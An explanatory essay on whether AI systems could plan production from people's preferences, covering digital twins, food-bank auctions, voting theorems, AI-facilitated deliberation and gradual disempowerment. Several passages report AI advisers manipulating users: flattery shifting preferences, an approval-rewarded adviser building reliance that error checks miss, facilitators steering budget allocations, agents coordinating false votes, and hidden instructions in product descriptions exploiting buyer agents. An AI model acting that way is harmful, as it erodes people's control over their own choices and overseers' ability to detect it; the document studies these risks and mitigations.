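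*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test. The researchers used digital twins of people who had each answered more than 500 questions, then compared them with the same people in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share an article or apply for a job. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the twins averaged 0.748. Twins with only demographic facts averaged 0.746, a model with no information about the person 0.734, and random answers 0.629.

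The full twins were somewhat better at telling people apart. Suppose two people rate how little control they feel on a scale of 1 to 7, and answer 2 and 4. Twins that answer 3 and 3 are each off by one, as are twins that answer 3 and 5, but only the second pair puts the two people in the right order. Correlation measures how well the twins' answers track such differences. It averaged about 0.20 for the full twins, against 0.145 with demographic facts alone. A correlation of 0.20 means the twins' answers could account for about 4 percent of the differences between people (0.20 squared). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better overall than the older GPT-4.1.

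A year later, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, reconstructed 12 experiments with the same pool of people. One tested whether describing the same choice in different words changes what people pick. The wording shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' by 0.94, so on average the twins looked roughly right. But the correlation between each person's departure from the average and their twin's was 0.003. The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028, and even the highest, 0.26, would help researchers only about as much as recruiting 7 percent more participants. In a second test, newer models and richer profiles improved some results but didn't reliably reduce the number of people researchers would have to ask.

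*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports something similar for personality scores predicted from people's writing. A model can have a low average error just by predicting values close to what is typical of the population.

A bakery ordering flour for the town needs only the total, so twins that are right on average could do that job well even if they were vague about every household. But filling Walter's box requires facts about Walter. The updated twins from Park and colleagues are better at matching individuals. Those built from both an interview and a survey matched the person 73 percent of the time and a generic profile 64 percent of the time, whereas Peng's twins were closer to the generic model than to the person. The newer model probably helped, and I suspect it also helped that the questions resembled material the twins already had.

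Peng's twins also expressed more acceptance of hiring by algorithm than the people they imitated, and rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. A government that used such twins to estimate how much automated decision-making people would accept could overestimate it.

### What the needs formula missed

A planner might allocate by need instead of trying to predict wants. Feeding America, the American food-bank network, did this from the late 1980s until 2005, when it began letting food banks bid for food. Prendergast (2017), one of the economists who helped design the change, describes it in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor*.

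Manufacturers and shops donate food to Feeding America, which passes it on to about 200 regional food banks. Under the old system, a formula measured each bank's need, roughly as the number of poor people in its area compared with the national average. Banks waited in a queue, and the one at the front had four to six hours to accept or refuse a truckload. It lost its place either way. As the formula's designers intended, a food bank with 1 percent more need received, on average, 1.01 percent more food by weight.

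But only about a quarter of the banks' food came through Feeding America. The rest came straight from local donors, and the head office knew little about those donations. It offered potatoes to the food bank in Idaho, whose warehouse was already full of them.

The new system gives each bank shares, an artificial currency, in proportion to the same measure of need, so banks in wealthy areas can't outbid the others with money they have raised. Twice a day the banks submit sealed bids for truckloads. At midnight the system redistributes the shares spent that day among all the banks, again according to need. Bids can be negative, so a bank can earn shares by taking a load that nobody wants. Smaller banks can borrow shares or bid jointly.

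Food banks bid as much for a pound of cereal as for 49 pounds of fresh produce, though the formula had counted all pounds equally. Banks that already had plenty of staples now bought small amounts of cereal and pasta, and often left shares unspent. Banks that were short of everything bought in bulk, and got 66 percent more of the cheaper food and 10 percent more of the expensive food than before. In *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, Prendergast (2022) estimates that the reallocation raised the value of the food by 21 percent, or $115 million a year. Small food banks acquired 72 percent more pounds per client than large ones, and donations rose by more than 100 million pounds.

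Need is useful as a guide, since the formula still decides how many shares each bank gets. It was a reasonable measure of how much each bank should be able to claim, but it contained no information about which food it should claim.

It is also weaker support for bidding than it looks. In *Choice by Design*, Altmann inferred what was in the warehouses from the bids alone. After winning a load, a bank bids less on similar food for a while and then returns, which gives a clue to how fast its stocks run down. By this estimate, stocks explain 93 percent of the otherwise unexplained variation in bidding. Most of what the formula lacked was therefore information about stocks, which a networked AI system with sensors in every warehouse could record.

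Sensors would not have shown how badly a food bank wanted a load. Altmann estimates that the switch was worth as much to the banks as 32.7 percent more food. He attributes 36 percent of that gain to letting banks signal how strongly they wanted a load, and 48 percent to offering many loads at once instead of one at a time.

The case has limits because the bidders are food-bank directors, who may be wrong about what hungry people want. Prendergast also points out that over a million pounds of food arrive every day, so a bank that loses an auction can wait for the next one. Someone bidding for the only available kidney couldn't wait for another.

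Feeding America's experience bears directly on preference models. It offered to bid for any food bank that described its needs in broad terms, but no bank has ever accepted, except for short periods when its director was on holiday. The experiments in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) had a similar result. Participants opted out of AI more often when it would act for them than when it would only advise them on the same task. But food banks are responsible for feeding thousands of clients, and people may be happy to hand over their weekly shop.

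### Wants that the system creates

The food banks' wants depended on their clients and their stock, and the auction only had to reveal them. A system that talks to people every day can also change the wants it is trying to measure.

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith made this argument about ordinary industry in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society* (1958). He objected to economists who justified more production by pointing to unsatisfied wants. Producers advertise and people copy their neighbours, so production creates many of the wants it satisfies. Galbraith compared economists who ignored this to a humanitarian who keeps raising money for hospital beds without noticing that the town doctor is running over pedestrians to fill them. He thought wants that depend on persuasion can't be very urgent, because nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food.

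Hayek, in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961), accepted Galbraith's premise but rejected his conclusion. He argued that, apart from food, shelter and sex, people learn nearly everything they want from living among others. Nobody would want novels if nobody had written any, but that doesn't make literature unimportant. He seems right, since Galbraith's test would exclude Walter's taste for rye, which he learned at his mother's table.

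Hayek's other argument was that no single producer can determine what people want. Every producer tries, but each is only one influence among many, and the buyer can still choose between them. He conceded that if a producer could deliberately determine people's wants, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity".

That concession matters a good deal in an automated economy. A planner that bakes all the bread, advises each household on what to eat and then records the household's orders has no rivals to dilute its influence. Hayek's point is stronger when many agents compete. But he also relied on the example of other people to offset any one producer's pressure, and their example offsets less of it if the neighbours' agents all run on the same model.

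In *Post-AGI Economies*, Perrier (2026) calls this problem a manipulation externality. An externality is an effect on other people that no price covers, such as smoke from a bakery's chimney. A manipulation externality is an unpriced effect on how another person comes to have their preferences. The bakery's neighbours can say how much the smoke bothers them, but if an agent has changed what Walter likes, asking him how much he minds doesn't help much, because his answer will reflect his changed preferences.

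Perrier shows that this undermines the second welfare theorem, which lets economists treat fairness and efficiency separately. According to the theorem, under certain conditions a society can reach any efficient distribution of goods by first moving money between people and then letting them trade. Suppose a town gives Walter enough money for rye and medicine, but before he goes shopping, an agent talks him into buying expensive cakes. The town doesn't get the distribution it aimed for, even though the prices were right and Walter bought the cakes willingly.

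Perrier's version of the theorem therefore adds conditions. Nobody may manipulate preferences in this way between the transfer and the shopping, and the authorities must be able to tell the intended outcome from one that only looks the same in the market data. Learning for oneself or from public information doesn't count as manipulation. This distinction is sensible but hard to enforce, since a recommendation can both inform Walter and manipulate him. The theorem also doesn't show how often manipulation happens.

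### Does AI advice change people?

Experiments from 2026 have found small shifts in people's preferences over weeks. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,364 people were split into four groups for three weeks. Three groups discussed personal topics with an AI that was flattering, neutral or challenging, and the fourth had no AI. People usually preferred advice from close friends and family to advice from AI. The flattering AI narrowed that gap by 0.37 points on a 7-point scale compared with the neutral one, mostly because people felt that it understood them, not because it made them more certain.

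*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a larger shift from less contact. After 28 days of five-minute conversations with an AI, the preference for AI in personal conversations rose from 25.4 to 31.9 percent, and the preference for humans fell from 82.1 to 76.5 percent. Most people still preferred humans, but the preference for AI grew with exposure, and a preference model fitted at the end of the month would treat the increased preference as simply what these people like.

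Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude for ones that could weaken a person's control over their own beliefs, values or actions. In one example, the AI wrote a delicate personal message and the user seemed to send it word for word. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. They were more common in personal matters such as relationships, and became more common over time. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to weaken their control, so a system that learned people's preferences from their approval would learn to have more such conversations.

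*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides good evidence on the other side. In the study, 1,500 participants received AI advice on 30 kinds of decision from economics and the social sciences. On average, the advice moved people away from their initial leanings, even though the AI flattered them and offered more considerations on their side. More flattery weakened this effect, but participants didn't prefer the more flattering version. Most of the experts surveyed had expected the advice to push people further towards their initial leanings.

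These results are compatible, because an adviser can give people useful facts about a particular decision while their habit of consulting it slowly grows. None of the studies followed people for longer than a few weeks or tested whether an AI can make them want different goods, so there is still little evidence of manufactured wants on the scale Galbraith feared.

### Correcting the model

People can ignore a recommendation, but *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explain why this protects them less over time. In the model, a person follows the advice some fraction of the time. Each message can raise that fraction in proportion to the room it has left to grow, and disuse lowers it a little each round.

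Suppose Walter starts by following his bread adviser 10 percent of the time, and that each week its messages close a tenth of the gap to full reliance while 2 percent of his reliance fades. After ten weeks he follows it 63 percent of the time, and his reliance eventually levels off at 83 percent. If the adviser then stopped encouraging him, his reliance would take about 34 weeks to halve. His taste in bread need not have changed, since Oberman leaves changes in wants to future work.

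An adviser rewarded for the user's approval has a reason to build up this reliance if the relationship lasts long enough. In one of Oberman's examples, the adviser's best strategy builds reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but never in sessions of fifteen. Checking each recommendation for errors wouldn't catch this, because a message can deepen reliance while recommending exactly what the person would have done anyway. Testing the adviser once, before release, doesn't help much either. Two measures work better, though neither restores control the person has already lost. A cap on influence, set from outside, limits how much control the person can lose, and wiping the adviser's memory often enough removes the reason to build reliance.

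The twins needed surprisingly little information about each person, so wiping the memory may not defeat the purpose of a preference model. When Park and colleagues deleted 80 percent of each interview, accuracy on the survey questions fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. When they replaced the transcript with a bullet-point summary, accuracy was 68.7 percent. Peng and colleagues found that a summary about a tenth as long as the full record worked about as well.

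So the system could throw away most of what it has observed and keep a page or two that the person can read. Walter could strike out "prefers sliced white" and write in the Sunday arrangement. This would give him insight into why he gets the bread he gets, and let his considered judgement override his purchase history. It would only work if the system based its orders on the page, which an auditor could test by changing an entry and checking whether the orders change.

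A system could ask people what they want before it shows them its guess. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people given AI advice become less willing to say "I don't know", even when the advice is wrong. When money was at stake, participants asked for advice much less often and were readier to withhold judgement, so the system could also let people spend from a real budget, as the food banks do. It would help if the adviser had no stake in what the bakery sells.

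Some changes are too slow for people to notice in themselves. The month-long study could detect the shift towards AI because it measured people's preferences at the start. A town could ask households what they like before the system begins advising them, and leave a randomly chosen group with an ordinary order form. If the advised households came to prefer whatever is cheapest to bake and the others didn't, the town would have good evidence that the system was changing the advised households' tastes.

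## How can many people's wishes become one set of instructions?

Even if every household in town had an accurate page like Walter's, together they would still ask for more than the mills and ovens could supply. A planner would need an objective with a weight for each household as well as for each good, and preference models don't contain the household weights. Walter's model shows what he would give up for rye, but not whether his rye should come before a neighbour's cake. An economy of many agents also has weights, though unwritten ones, because an agent's influence depends on how much it can spend.

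People can set the weights by spending, by voting, or by agreeing on a formula for total welfare. They can also let the machine choose.

### Spending as a vote

In an imaginary economy of ten people, one has an income of 910 and the other nine have 10 each. The total is 1,000, so the first person has 91 percent of the say in what gets made. If a bakery sells 100 hours of oven time to the highest bidders and everyone spends their whole income there, the price settles at 10 an hour. The rich person gets 91 hours for wedding cakes, and the others get one hour each for bread. If all ten had incomes of 100, with the same ovens and the same tastes, cakes would get 10 hours and bread would get 90.

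A real person with 910 would spend most of the extra money on things the others never buy, rather than on 91 times as much bread. So inequality does the most damage when luxuries and basics compete for the same ovens, land or electricity.

One advantage of spending over voting is that different people can get different things. If nine people like white bread, one likes rye, and the town votes on one kind of bread, everyone gets white. If all ten have equal incomes and shop for themselves, about a tenth of the loaves will be rye, unless the fixed cost of a rye batch is too high.

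But equal incomes don't make people equally well off. If one of the ten needs insulin that costs 60, that person has 40 left while everyone else has 100. To leave everyone with the same amount after medical costs, the town would have to give the diabetic 154 and the others 94 each, a decision the market can't make.

#### What the welfare theorems promise

The main formal argument for letting people guide production through their spending rests on two results that Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved in general form in the early 1950s. The first welfare theorem is that a competitive market reaches a Pareto efficient outcome, meaning nobody could be made better off without making somebody else worse off. The theorem assumes that everything people care about has a price, that no buyer or seller is big enough to move prices, that people always want a little more of something, and that nobody's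 actions harm or help others without payment.

The proof is short. Suppose another feasible plan would make one person better off and nobody worse off. The person who gains could not have afforded the new bundle, or they would have bought it already. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their old one, since otherwise they could have had it and spent the change on something better. Added up at market prices, the new plan is therefore worth more than what the economy makes now. But firms already make the most valuable output they can at those prices, so no such plan exists. (The shadow prices for bread and medicine ruled out a plan worth more than 260 in the same way.)

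The theorem does not guarantee fairness. An economy in which one person gets 91 oven hours is efficient, because giving any of those hours to someone else would make the first person worse off. Under the second welfare theorem, fairness depends on transfers of income before trading starts, and the theorem holds only if production has no large fixed costs or economies of scale.

Redistributing income without side effects has always been difficult in practice. The theorem only covers transfers that don't depend on what people do, and a tax on wages leads some people to work less. Full automation would remove much of this problem because nobody would earn wages, but a tax on machines could still discourage people from building them.

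Perrier has also restated the first theorem for an economy with autonomous AI, and finds that the old proof works if seven conditions hold:

- Before trading starts, people settle who counts. They have to classify each AI system as a tool, as somebody's delegate or as a being whose own welfare matters.
- Every right that bears on people's freedom has a price, an owner or legal protection.
- A person's agent wants what the person wants, or else something like liability makes it choose as if it did.
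- Nobody can shape another person's beliefs or tastes without paying for it or answering to a rule.
- Buyers can check the quality and origin of what they buy, and know who is liable for it.
- Everyone takes prices as given, and people choose what is best for them.
- Small changes in what people have never cause sudden jumps in welfare, and there is always something for sale that they want more of.

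Today's agent markets already break several of these conditions. The German petrol stations whose software kept prices up weren't taking prices as given, and the sellers who hid instructions in their descriptions were exploiting buyers that couldn't check. When a condition fails, the market may still be efficient, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

Perrier also gives a limit on the harm a poor agent can do. Suppose Walter's welfare and his agent's objective use the same scale and never differ by more than 3 points for any basket he can afford. At worst, the agent overrates the basket it buys by 3 and underrates his best basket by 3, so Walter loses at most 6. This is reassuring if the agent is nearly right about everything, but an agent that is right on average and badly wrong about salt could lose him much more.

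The condition about who counts matters most for human control. Perrier points out that an outcome can be efficient under one list of who counts and wasteful under another, without claiming that any current AI has welfare. If the machines in Critch's production web were on the list, an economy that grew only for their benefit could be efficient. Prices can't settle who belongs on the list, because the list has to exist before prices mean anything.

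### Voting on the plan

A town that doesn't want the outcome to depend on incomes can vote. Suppose three districts must share 60 units of flour, and the planner offers them three plans.

| Plan | Northside | Riverside | Harbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 20 | 10 | 30 |

Each district votes for whichever plan gives it more. B beats A with the votes of Riverside and Harbour, C beats B with the votes of Northside and Harbour, and A beats C with the votes of Northside and Riverside. Each plan therefore loses to one of the others, a possibility the Marquis de Condorcet noticed in 1785.

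If the town holds two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining plan, whoever sets the order can choose the winning plan without casting a vote. C wins if the first vote is A against B, A wins if it is B against C, and B wins if it is A against C.

Offering more plans doesn't help. Equal shares of 20 would lose to a plan that gave Northside and Riverside 30 each and Harbour nothing. That plan would lose to one that gave Northside 40, Harbour 20 and Riverside nothing. However the town divides the flour, two districts can do better by taking from the third.

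#### Arrow's theorem

Arrow showed in 1951 that no way of counting can avoid the circle if there are at least three options and a few modest requirements apply. The method must turn people's rankings, whatever they are, into one consistent ranking for the group. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too. The group's ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two. And there must be no dictator, a person whose preferences always prevail.

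The districts' preferences illustrate the core of the proof. Suppose that Northside and Harbour can always settle a question when they agree. They both prefer C to B, so the group must rank C above B. Only Northside prefers A to B. If the group ranks A above B, Northside has overruled the other two. If it doesn't, B is at least level with A, and since C is above B, C must be above A. But only Harbour prefers C to A, so Harbour has overruled the other two. The group's ranking of a pair can depend only on how the districts rank that pair, so whichever district prevailed will win every time the same disagreement comes up. A further step extends its power to every pair of options. In any group that can settle questions by agreeing, repeating the argument eventually leaves one person with that power.

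Methods that people use give up one of the requirements. For example, a points system might give each district's favourite plan 2 points, its next choice 1 and its last choice 0. All three plans then score 3. If Riverside comes to prefer C to A, with B still its favourite, A drops to 2 points and B stays at 3. B is now ahead of A, although no district has changed which of the two it prefers. Under such a system, a planner could affect a choice between bread and cattle feed by adding an option about fuel.

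Some questions avoid the problem because the answers lie along a line. Suppose the town is deciding how many days' flour to keep in reserve, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. If three people's favourites are 10, 20 and 60 days, then 20 beats every other number in a majority vote. The economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that the middle favourite always wins such a vote. Lying doesn't help either. For example, if the person who wants 10 days asks for none, the middle answer is still 20. A planner could therefore safely consult people about many single quantities. But the options for dividing flour between districts don't lie along a line, and neither do the options in most other allocation decisions.

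#### When lying pays

In the vote that started with A against B, C won when everyone voted honestly, and Riverside got only 10 units. If Riverside had voted for A in the first round, even though it prefers B, A would have beaten B and then C, and Riverside would have got 20 units.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved separately, in 1973 and 1975, that under any voting method with three or more possible results, someone will sometimes get a better result by misreporting what they want. The only exception is a method in which one voter always decides the result.

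Few voters exploit this today, because it takes some calculation and good information about how others will vote. A household's agent could manage both. In a large electorate a single agent would rarely change the result, but a hundred thousand agents running on one model could coordinate on the same false preferences to report.

Both theorems would still apply to a planner that used preference models instead of ballots. Arrow's applies to people's true rankings, however the planner learns them, and people who knew that the planner was modeling their preferences would have the same reasons to misrepresent them as voters do.

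If the decision were repeated, the districts could use A one week, B the next and C the week after. Each would receive 60 units over three weeks, and the circle would no longer matter much. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) studies a more general case, in which people vote on a rule that a system will apply repeatedly. The rule scores each item by a weighted sum of its features and ranks the items by score. A clinic might rank patients by severity and waiting time, for instance, with voters disagreeing about the weights. The aim is to find a single set of weights whose rankings serve each group of voters in proportion to its size over the long run. That seems a better standard for a planner's objective than winning one vote, because a majority that wins every week can leave the same people with nothing every week.

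### A formula for total welfare

Unlike prices and votes, a welfare formula requires comparing how much something matters to different people. The simplest version scores how good each plan is for each person, adds up each plan's scores and picks the plan with the highest total.

Suppose one spare loaf could go to Ana or to Ben. Ana's preference model scores it at 3 and Ben's at 2, so Ana gets it. If the programmers double every number in Ben's model, it still predicts the same choices, because bread is worth as much to him relative to everything else. But the loaf now scores 4 for Ben, so he gets it. Purchase records can't show which scale is right, because each person chooses only among their own options. Lionel Robbins pressed this objection in the 1930s, and many economists concluded that economics should not make such comparisons between people.

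Money is not a common scale for how strongly people want things, because the person with 910 might offer 20 for a loaf while a person with 10 could bid at most 10, however hungry they were. Another approach is to multiply people's numbers together instead of adding them. Doubling Ben's numbers then doubles the score of every plan and leaves their order unchanged. But the formula ignores real differences in how strongly people feel as well as imaginary ones.

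Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale showed in 1959 that if people's purchases all rise in proportion to their incomes, a competitive market already maximises the product of everyone's numbers, each raised to a power equal to that person's income. If one person has an income of 910 and the others have 10 each, the market therefore gives that person 91 times the weight of anyone else. Equal incomes would give everyone the same weight.

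John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if people and society both handle risk consistently, and society follows any preference that everyone shares, then society must be maximising a weighted sum of people's welfare. His theorem doesn't determine how much weight each person's welfare gets.

Rough comparisons between people can still be good enough. Economists often assume that an extra unit of income matters half as much to someone with twice the income. On that assumption, a unit matters 91 times as much to someone with 10 as to someone with 910. Even if that estimate were ten times too high, moving the unit to the poorer person would still raise the total benefit. Nurses in an emergency department compare strangers' needs all day, and people accept those comparisons as meaningful. Close cases are harder, and a planner with millions of households would face them constantly.

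A system that talks to people could ask how much they care about something, but people would learn to exaggerate. The food banks' artificial currency handles this fairly well, because a bank that overstates how much it wants one load spends more shares on it and has fewer left for the next. How much weight each bank gets is a public decision, but each bank decides for itself which goods to bid on.

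### Leaving it to the machine

Each of these methods requires people to agree on incomes, a voting procedure or weights. People could instead ask a sufficiently wise AI to work out who should get what. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, includes a version of this idea for a time when AI has become so cheap and effective that most people can no longer earn a living.

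Amodei thought a large universal basic income might be part of the answer. Another possibility was a capitalist economy of AI systems that would give people resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans", a judgement that would ultimately derive from human values. He said that all such solutions had "tons of possible problems", that nobody could know whether they made sense without a lot of experimentation, and that people would have to prevent exploitative or dystopian outcomes.

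The passage drew little notice until the investor Bill Gurley began criticising it in 2026. NDTV's *"Anthropic Thinks It's Creating A God" Say Veteran Investors* quotes Gurley as saying that the essay's title, taken from a poem about machines watching over people, "sounds like overlord to me". On 25 November, Mills (2026) cited the passage in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, which reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity should, in many cases, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had already written that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that people should have agency over the future.

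Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. Infobae's *Ceder la gobernanza a la IA es una mala idea* (2026) summarises his argument. Defenders of autocracy have claimed since ancient Greece and Rome that it decides faster and better than democracy. Amodei wrote that even if they were right, nobody should give up legitimacy and self-determination in exchange, and that this applies "word for word" to government by AI. According to Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), he also said that the Axios report had confused governing with doing a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a drug. Axios stood by its report.

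The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* pointed out that Amodei's denial did not address his earlier remarks, including one in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical cases. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and finds more explicit statements from other leaders at Anthropic.

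The essay is weak evidence that Amodei wants machines to allocate resources, since he listed the idea among several and endorsed none. But his distinction between tasks and government doesn't hold for allocation. Scheduling a bakery is a task, and it includes deciding that Northside gets 30 units of flour and Harbour gets 10, which is the kind of decision governments have long fought over.

Some people would welcome the handover. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes the essayist Scott Alexander, who, once people were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned, would rather let it choose its own direction than keep directing it. Mills reports a more ordinary argument, that once AI is demonstrably better than people at preventing disasters or curing diseases, it would be irrational or even unethical to refuse to give it control. Supporters of this argument compare it to the case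 for self-driving cars.

The comparison works for cars because nearly everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better, so accident figures can be used to decide who should drive. There are no such figures for dividing flour, because the districts disagree about which divisions are better. Deriving the answer from "human values" doesn't help if those values conflict, because the machine still has to combine them, and Arrow's theorem applies to that too. A single mind can rank every plan consistently, but a dictator can do the same, so consistency doesn't make the ranking democratic. Teslo objects that it is hard to see what democracy would mean under such a system, or when most of humanity would have consented to it.

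Amodei wants democratic processes to govern AI. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that a truly democratic approach is incompatible with building machines to replace people, because nobody voted to build them and nobody would if given the chance. On that view, the AI companies control the agenda, much like the official who schedules the votes on flour.

### Trials of AI-assisted choice

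AI can also help people to choose without choosing for them. In 2022 Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind published an experiment on an approach they called Democratic AI. People played in groups of four, starting with unequal amounts of money. They could put money into a shared fund, which grew by 60 percent and was then paid out according to a rule.

Different rules favor different people. If one player has 2 coins and contributes both, while another has 10 and contributes 5, paying in proportion to coins contributed gives the richer player two and a half times as much. Paying in proportion to the share of their own money each player contributed gives the poorer player twice as much. The AI learned a rule by practising on simulated players modelled on the behaviour of real ones, with winning their votes as its only goal. New players then tried both the AI's rule and a standard one,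 and majorities voted for the AI's. That rule reduced the initial inequality and paid less to players who held their money back.

That result shows that an AI can find a popular rule without anyone telling it what is fair. The researchers still chose the game and the rules that the AI's rule had to beat. Winning a majority is also a risky target, since an AI seeking votes from the three districts could offer 30 units each to Northside and Riverside and nothing to Harbour.

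The Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and described by Google DeepMind researchers in 2024, helps a small group agree on a written statement about a public question. Members first write down their opinions. One language model drafts possible group statements, a second predicts how far each person would endorse them, and the machine presents the one with the best predicted support. The members criticise it and the machine revises it. Just over 56 percent of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) adds that groups were less divided afterwards, that the revised statements won more approval, and that the machine weighed majority and minority opinions in proportion to their size.

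Critics have focused on the target. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe, who argues that Habermas saw consensus as a precondition for proper discussion rather than its goal. Palomo Hernández argues that the choice of target, training data and counting method already implies a view of what deliberation is for. In the flour example, a machine looking for a statement everyone could endorse might well produce one that favours fair shares but leaves out the numbers.

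#### Steering a small budget

Newer trials are less encouraging, partly because they measure more. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three divided a real $7,200 between charities. In each round, a group saw three of nine charities, discussed them by text for five minutes and then allocated a budget. An AI facilitator joined the discussion in most rounds. It made no significant difference to how closely the groups agreed, though they already agreed so closely that there was little room for improvement.

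Facilitation did change where the money went. One kind of facilitator, which stepped in when a discussion showed a known fault, such as agreeing too early, lowered the average share for the Global Fund for Women by 5.5 percentage points compared with groups that had no facilitator. Another kind, which mainly summarised, lowered it by 3.8 points. Judging from the transcripts, the facilitators seem to have kept repeating proposals that one person had made, including unusual ones, which made them look like the natural starting point. This analysis was not planned in advance, so the exact sizes of the effects need confirming.

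People preferred to have the facilitator anyway, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive, but the transcripts show that participants' turns were divided about as unevenly as before. In one version of the experiment, three people together typed an average of 116 words per round, while the AI typed 539.

The researchers chose the nine charities. They also gave more weight to groups that agreed, so a group with a stubborn dissenter had less influence over the money. People in a town using such a system would need to know about both decisions, which satisfaction surveys would not reveal.

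Agreement may be the wrong goal. Political scientists call it losers' consent when people accept a decision that went against them. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 181 people on workplace policies, in which some took part in an AI interview and some saw a display of other participants' experiences in their own voices. It reports that well-designed systems can strengthen understanding between people who still disagree. A planner has to disappoint somebody every week, so this understanding may be more useful than a statement everyone can sign.

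#### Agents that vote for people

Nobody could take part in a discussion about every good in an economy, so one option is to send an AI instead. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) uses data from an online experiment in Brazil to study whether digital twins can predict people's views on policy proposals they have not yet considered. It treats attacks on the twins as a separate danger.

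*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that puts the idea into practice. Each agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of the user's views. It then joins debates on its own, writes an opinion, may propose a joint statement, and ranks everyone's proposals. The site combines the rankings with the Schulze method, which compares the options in pairs and, if the majorities form a circle, overrides the weakest. The three flour plans would tie under this method, since all three majorities are two to one. By May 2026 the site had hosted 140 debates with 159 agents.

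Opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike than opinions that followed an interview on the topic. Their average similarity to others in the same debate was 0.745, against 0.649 after an interview, on a measure where 1 means identical. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase, although almost all the agents had a substantial record of their user's views. Longer records did not make opinions more distinctive. If agents fill gaps in their information about users with the underlying model's views, the result of a vote among a million agents will partly reflect the model's views instead of the users'.

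Control over the agenda is more widely shared here than in the other trials, because any agent can add a proposal. Two AI judges rated how well the winning statements represented the agents and how specific they were. The site's own method scored highest on representation, but only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 on specificity. A single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9 on specificity. One judge rated that model's statements as much less representative than an ordinary summary and the other rated them as much more representative, so the representation scores shouldn't be given much weight. The vagueness matters more for production, because an oven schedule needs numbers, and if the collective statement lacks them, whoever writes the schedule makes the real decision.

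Users can read and change everything their agents write, and each week the site emails them the action most likely to have misrepresented them. Of the 91 people whose agents submitted an opinion on the site, only 8 revised one. The other 83 may have been content, or they may never have looked. Correcting an agent's memory affects only future debates, so the more debates an agent joins while misunderstanding its user, the more wrong opinions it leaves behind.

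## Do people lose influence over production when it no longer needs their work?

Spending, voting and welfare formulas can turn people's wishes into instructions for a planner, but whoever runs the planner also needs a reason to follow them. Owners and governments have one today because production needs people. A mill that treats its staff badly may lose them, and a government that ruins its workers loses the taxes they pay. In a total automation economy, owners and governments would no longer have this reason.

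*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of what might follow if production no longer needed people's work. Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in running them. This can happen even if each machine does what its owner asked.

### The argument in five claims

The economic part of the argument rests on five claims:

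- Economies serve people largely because they depend on people's work.
- AI, unlike earlier machines, can replace nearly all of that work.
- Competition pushes firms and governments to hand over decisions as well.
- People who neither earn wages nor make decisions lose most of their influence over what the economy produces.
- Governments and culture will not reliably correct this, and can make it worse.

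People influence an economy explicitly when they mean to, for example by striking, boycotting a company or voting for a regulation. They also influence it implicitly, without trying. A barista goes to work for her wages, but her work also helps supply the town with coffee. When she spends those wages on shoes and rent, she makes it profitable for somebody to make shoes in her size and let flats she can afford. Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit kind matters more. It is also easy to overlook, because every economy so far has had it.

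They illustrate this dependence with two American figures. Consumer spending made up about 70 percent of GDP in 2024, and the labour share was about 60 percent, which they describe as remarkably stable for over a century. Newer data make it look less stable. The US government's measure for businesses outside farming was 65 percent in the early 1950s, according to Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed. By the third quarter of 2026 it was 53.0 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The 60 percent figure covers a different part of the economy, so it isn't directly comparable with these two, but the 12-point fall is within a single series.

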